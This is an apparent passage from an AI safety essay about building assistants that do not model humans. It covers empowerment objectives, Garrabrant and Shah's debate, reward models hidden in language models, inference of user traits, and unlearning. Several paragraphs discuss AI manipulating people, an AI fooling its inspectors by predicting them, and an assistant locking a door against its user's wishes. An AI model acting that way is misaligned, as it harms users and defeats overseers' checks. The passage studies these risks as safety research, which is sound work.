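If an assistant has time to open only one of four doors in the corridor, it needs 2 bits of information about what the person wants to be sure of picking the right one. Aiming to increase her options provides none of that information, because each door adds as many options as any other. If the assistant can open all four, it doesn't need the information. The loss from not modelling what she wants therefore depends on how often the assistant has to choose among options. This loss was noticeable in Du and colleagues' grid,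 where inferring the goal from a short, correct list of possible goals was faster.

Shah thought research on AI without human models would matter only if developers could hold back their most useful systems, either because the whole world had agreed to or because one developer was far ahead. When he reviewed the post later, he asked for examples of how such an AI would make the future go well. He knew of two and had serious qualms about both. Garrabrant's own example, which he called silly, was to have an AI that understands only science turn Jupiter into a computer, and then to use that computer to consult a vast number of simulated people. Shah guessed that training AI on the work of people who have AI helpers was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

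These objections concern AI powerful enough to decide the world's future. A hospital robot is not that powerful, so a hospital could reasonably accept a clumsier one in exchange for it knowing less about patients.

There is also a case for using systems without human models as a backup. One commenter imagined three safety measures, each with a 60% chance of working in an accident, where any one of them is enough. At least one would work in about 94% of accidents if they fail independently, but in only 60% if they always fail together, perhaps because all three rely on the same flawed human model.

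### A line that an overseer could check

Garrabrant later said that the post had left out his strongest reason. In a conversation with Shah in February 2021, he explained that by calling modelling and manipulation "close" he mainly meant that an overseer would struggle to tell them apart, rather than that a system would drift from one to the other. He thought that after 20 years of serious effort, people might be able to look inside an AI and see whether it was reasoning about physics or about people. But he had no hope that they could distinguish honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning, so he thought it would be simpler to forbid all reasoning about people.

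No personal assistant can obey that rule. Even the grid assistant reasons about where a person can step. A designer could try allowing models of what a person can do while forbidding models of what she will choose. Checking that a program follows this restriction is easy when the program is as small as the grid assistant, but would be much harder for a large neural network. The distinction is also less clear with real people. If someone is too frightened of heights to cross a bridge, a capability model could reasonably either count crossing it as something she can do or leave it out.

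Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He thinks how much an AI models humans depends mainly on its task, with transistor design requiring little modelling and marketing a lot. During the conversation he came to accept that an AI also learns about people when they give feedback on how it works, not just on its results. Using numbers he admitted were made up, he suggested that such feedback might multiply a physics AI's information about people by ten but add only 1% to a marketing AI's. An assistant that spends all day with one person is presumably closer to the marketing AI, whatever its objective.

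### What the objective uses and what the system knows

Most of the disagreement so far is about what a system knows. Empowerment-based methods mainly change what it is rewarded for. An assistant that plans ahead picks its action like this:

```
action = the a that maximizes E[ measured empowerment | a, everything the system knows ]
```

The grid assistant contains no preference model. A language model with the same objective could still encode a lot about what the person it assists wants, because it was trained on a huge amount of text in which people describe their wishes and complain when they don't get them.

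That knowledge can hurt her even though the objective doesn't include her wishes. Suppose she is in the corridor where each door locks behind her for good, and the assistant gets credit for her empowerment on every step she stays there. It has time to lock only one of the eight doors. If it knows that she wants to play the piano in room B, it will lock B, because she is most likely to use that door.

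The same distinction divides Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons. The risks from threats and wrongly encoded values depend on what the objective refers to, so they apply even to a simple capability model. The risks of manipulation, mind crime and unexpected agents come from what the system knows or simulates, which a new objective doesn't remove. Whether people can check the system independently depends on both, because an AI can fool its inspectors only if it can predict them and gains from their approval. An empowerment objective could remove the direct reward for approval, but developers would still tend to keep the versions that impressed them.

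How much of a preference model does an ordinary language model contain? Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general one. Their reward for adding token a to a text s is

```
reward(s, a) = α · log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)
```

Here π(a | s) is the probability the language model assigns to the token, s′ is the text with the token added, V is the same network's estimate of how much reward can still follow, and α sets the scale. When the rewards are added up over a whole reply, all the V terms cancel except one that is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so the more likely reply gets the higher reward. At α = 1, a reply that is four times as likely as another scores 1.39 more, and the standard formula for turning such scores into choices predicts that people would prefer it 80% of the time.

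The proof assumes that the people who wrote the training text chose their words almost perfectly for the reward in question. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also lists this assumption. The assumption is strong because people often write things that nobody wants to read. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every language model accurately represents human wishes. The experiments are better evidence that language models contain much of this information. Li and colleagues report that their reward outperformed using a language model as a judge, and that it could outperform reward models trained on human ratings.

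Language models also infer things about the particular person they are talking to. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users stated their social class at the start of a conversation, and at the end the models still ranked the correct class as most likely at least 99% of the time. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for traits users had not stated. They ran a language model on a conversation and compressed its internal activity into 128 numbers. They then gave the numbers and a multiple-choice question about the user to a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. The researchers adjusted the compression until both copies gave similar answers.

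They could then edit the numbers and watch what changed. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, edits to a single trait flipped 78% of the answers about it, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. The edits were not very precise, as they also changed 37% of the answers about other traits. But changing the intentions that the model attributed to the user also changed whether it refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same. Such a model would already represent the user's traits and intentions before anyone added an empowerment objective.

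### Removing what a model knows about people

To build a language model without knowledge of people, developers would have to remove that knowledge or keep the model from learning it. Research on removing knowledge, called unlearning, has made progress with narrow subjects. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that stores what it learns from the Harry Potter books in a separate component. With that component switched off, the model did about as well on the books as one retrained without them. When given an opening sentence about Mr Dursley of Privet Drive, the model with the component off continued coherently without mentioning anything else from the series.

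Removing knowledge from a model after training is less reliable. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) lists manipulation among the dangerous skills that models can acquire from their training text. It cites evidence that ordinary safety training hides such knowledge instead of removing it, and that even specialized unlearning is easy to reverse. The unlearning method it proposes is harder to reverse than earlier ones. *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing a subject during initial training made it substantially harder to teach back than filtering it out of the training text or unlearning it later, with limited damage to other abilities.

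Both kinds of success depend on identifying which text or knowledge belongs to the subject. That is easy for seven novels and possible for a branch of biology, but almost all human writing contains information about what people do and want. Even a recipe reveals what its author likes to eat. Methods for deleting facts may also work poorly on social skills. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic language are different problems because models represent them differently.

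*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to deleting a model of people, although it aimed to find where language models keep theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. In a typical test, Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the model has to predict what Sam thinks is inside. The researchers identified the parameters that mattered most for these tests, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary text, and overwrote the remaining ones from that set with an average value.

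Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with eight billion, made it much worse at theory-of-mind tests. It could still predict ordinary text almost as well as before, but most of the models also did worse on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and they had trouble copying long passages. The changed parameters are closely involved in tracking where words are in a text. Wu and colleagues found no parameters with this effect in Jamba, a model that tracks position differently, and its theory-of-mind scores rose after the change.

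The experiment seems to have damaged something that models need for reading in general, and their theory of mind got worse too. It gives little reason to think that knowledge of people is stored in one place where developers could remove it.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in a computer-generated world instead. They wrote that such an AI is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. An assistant trained this way could learn to clear boxes from a doorway, much as the grid assistant does, but its owner couldn't tell it in plain English which doorway she meant.
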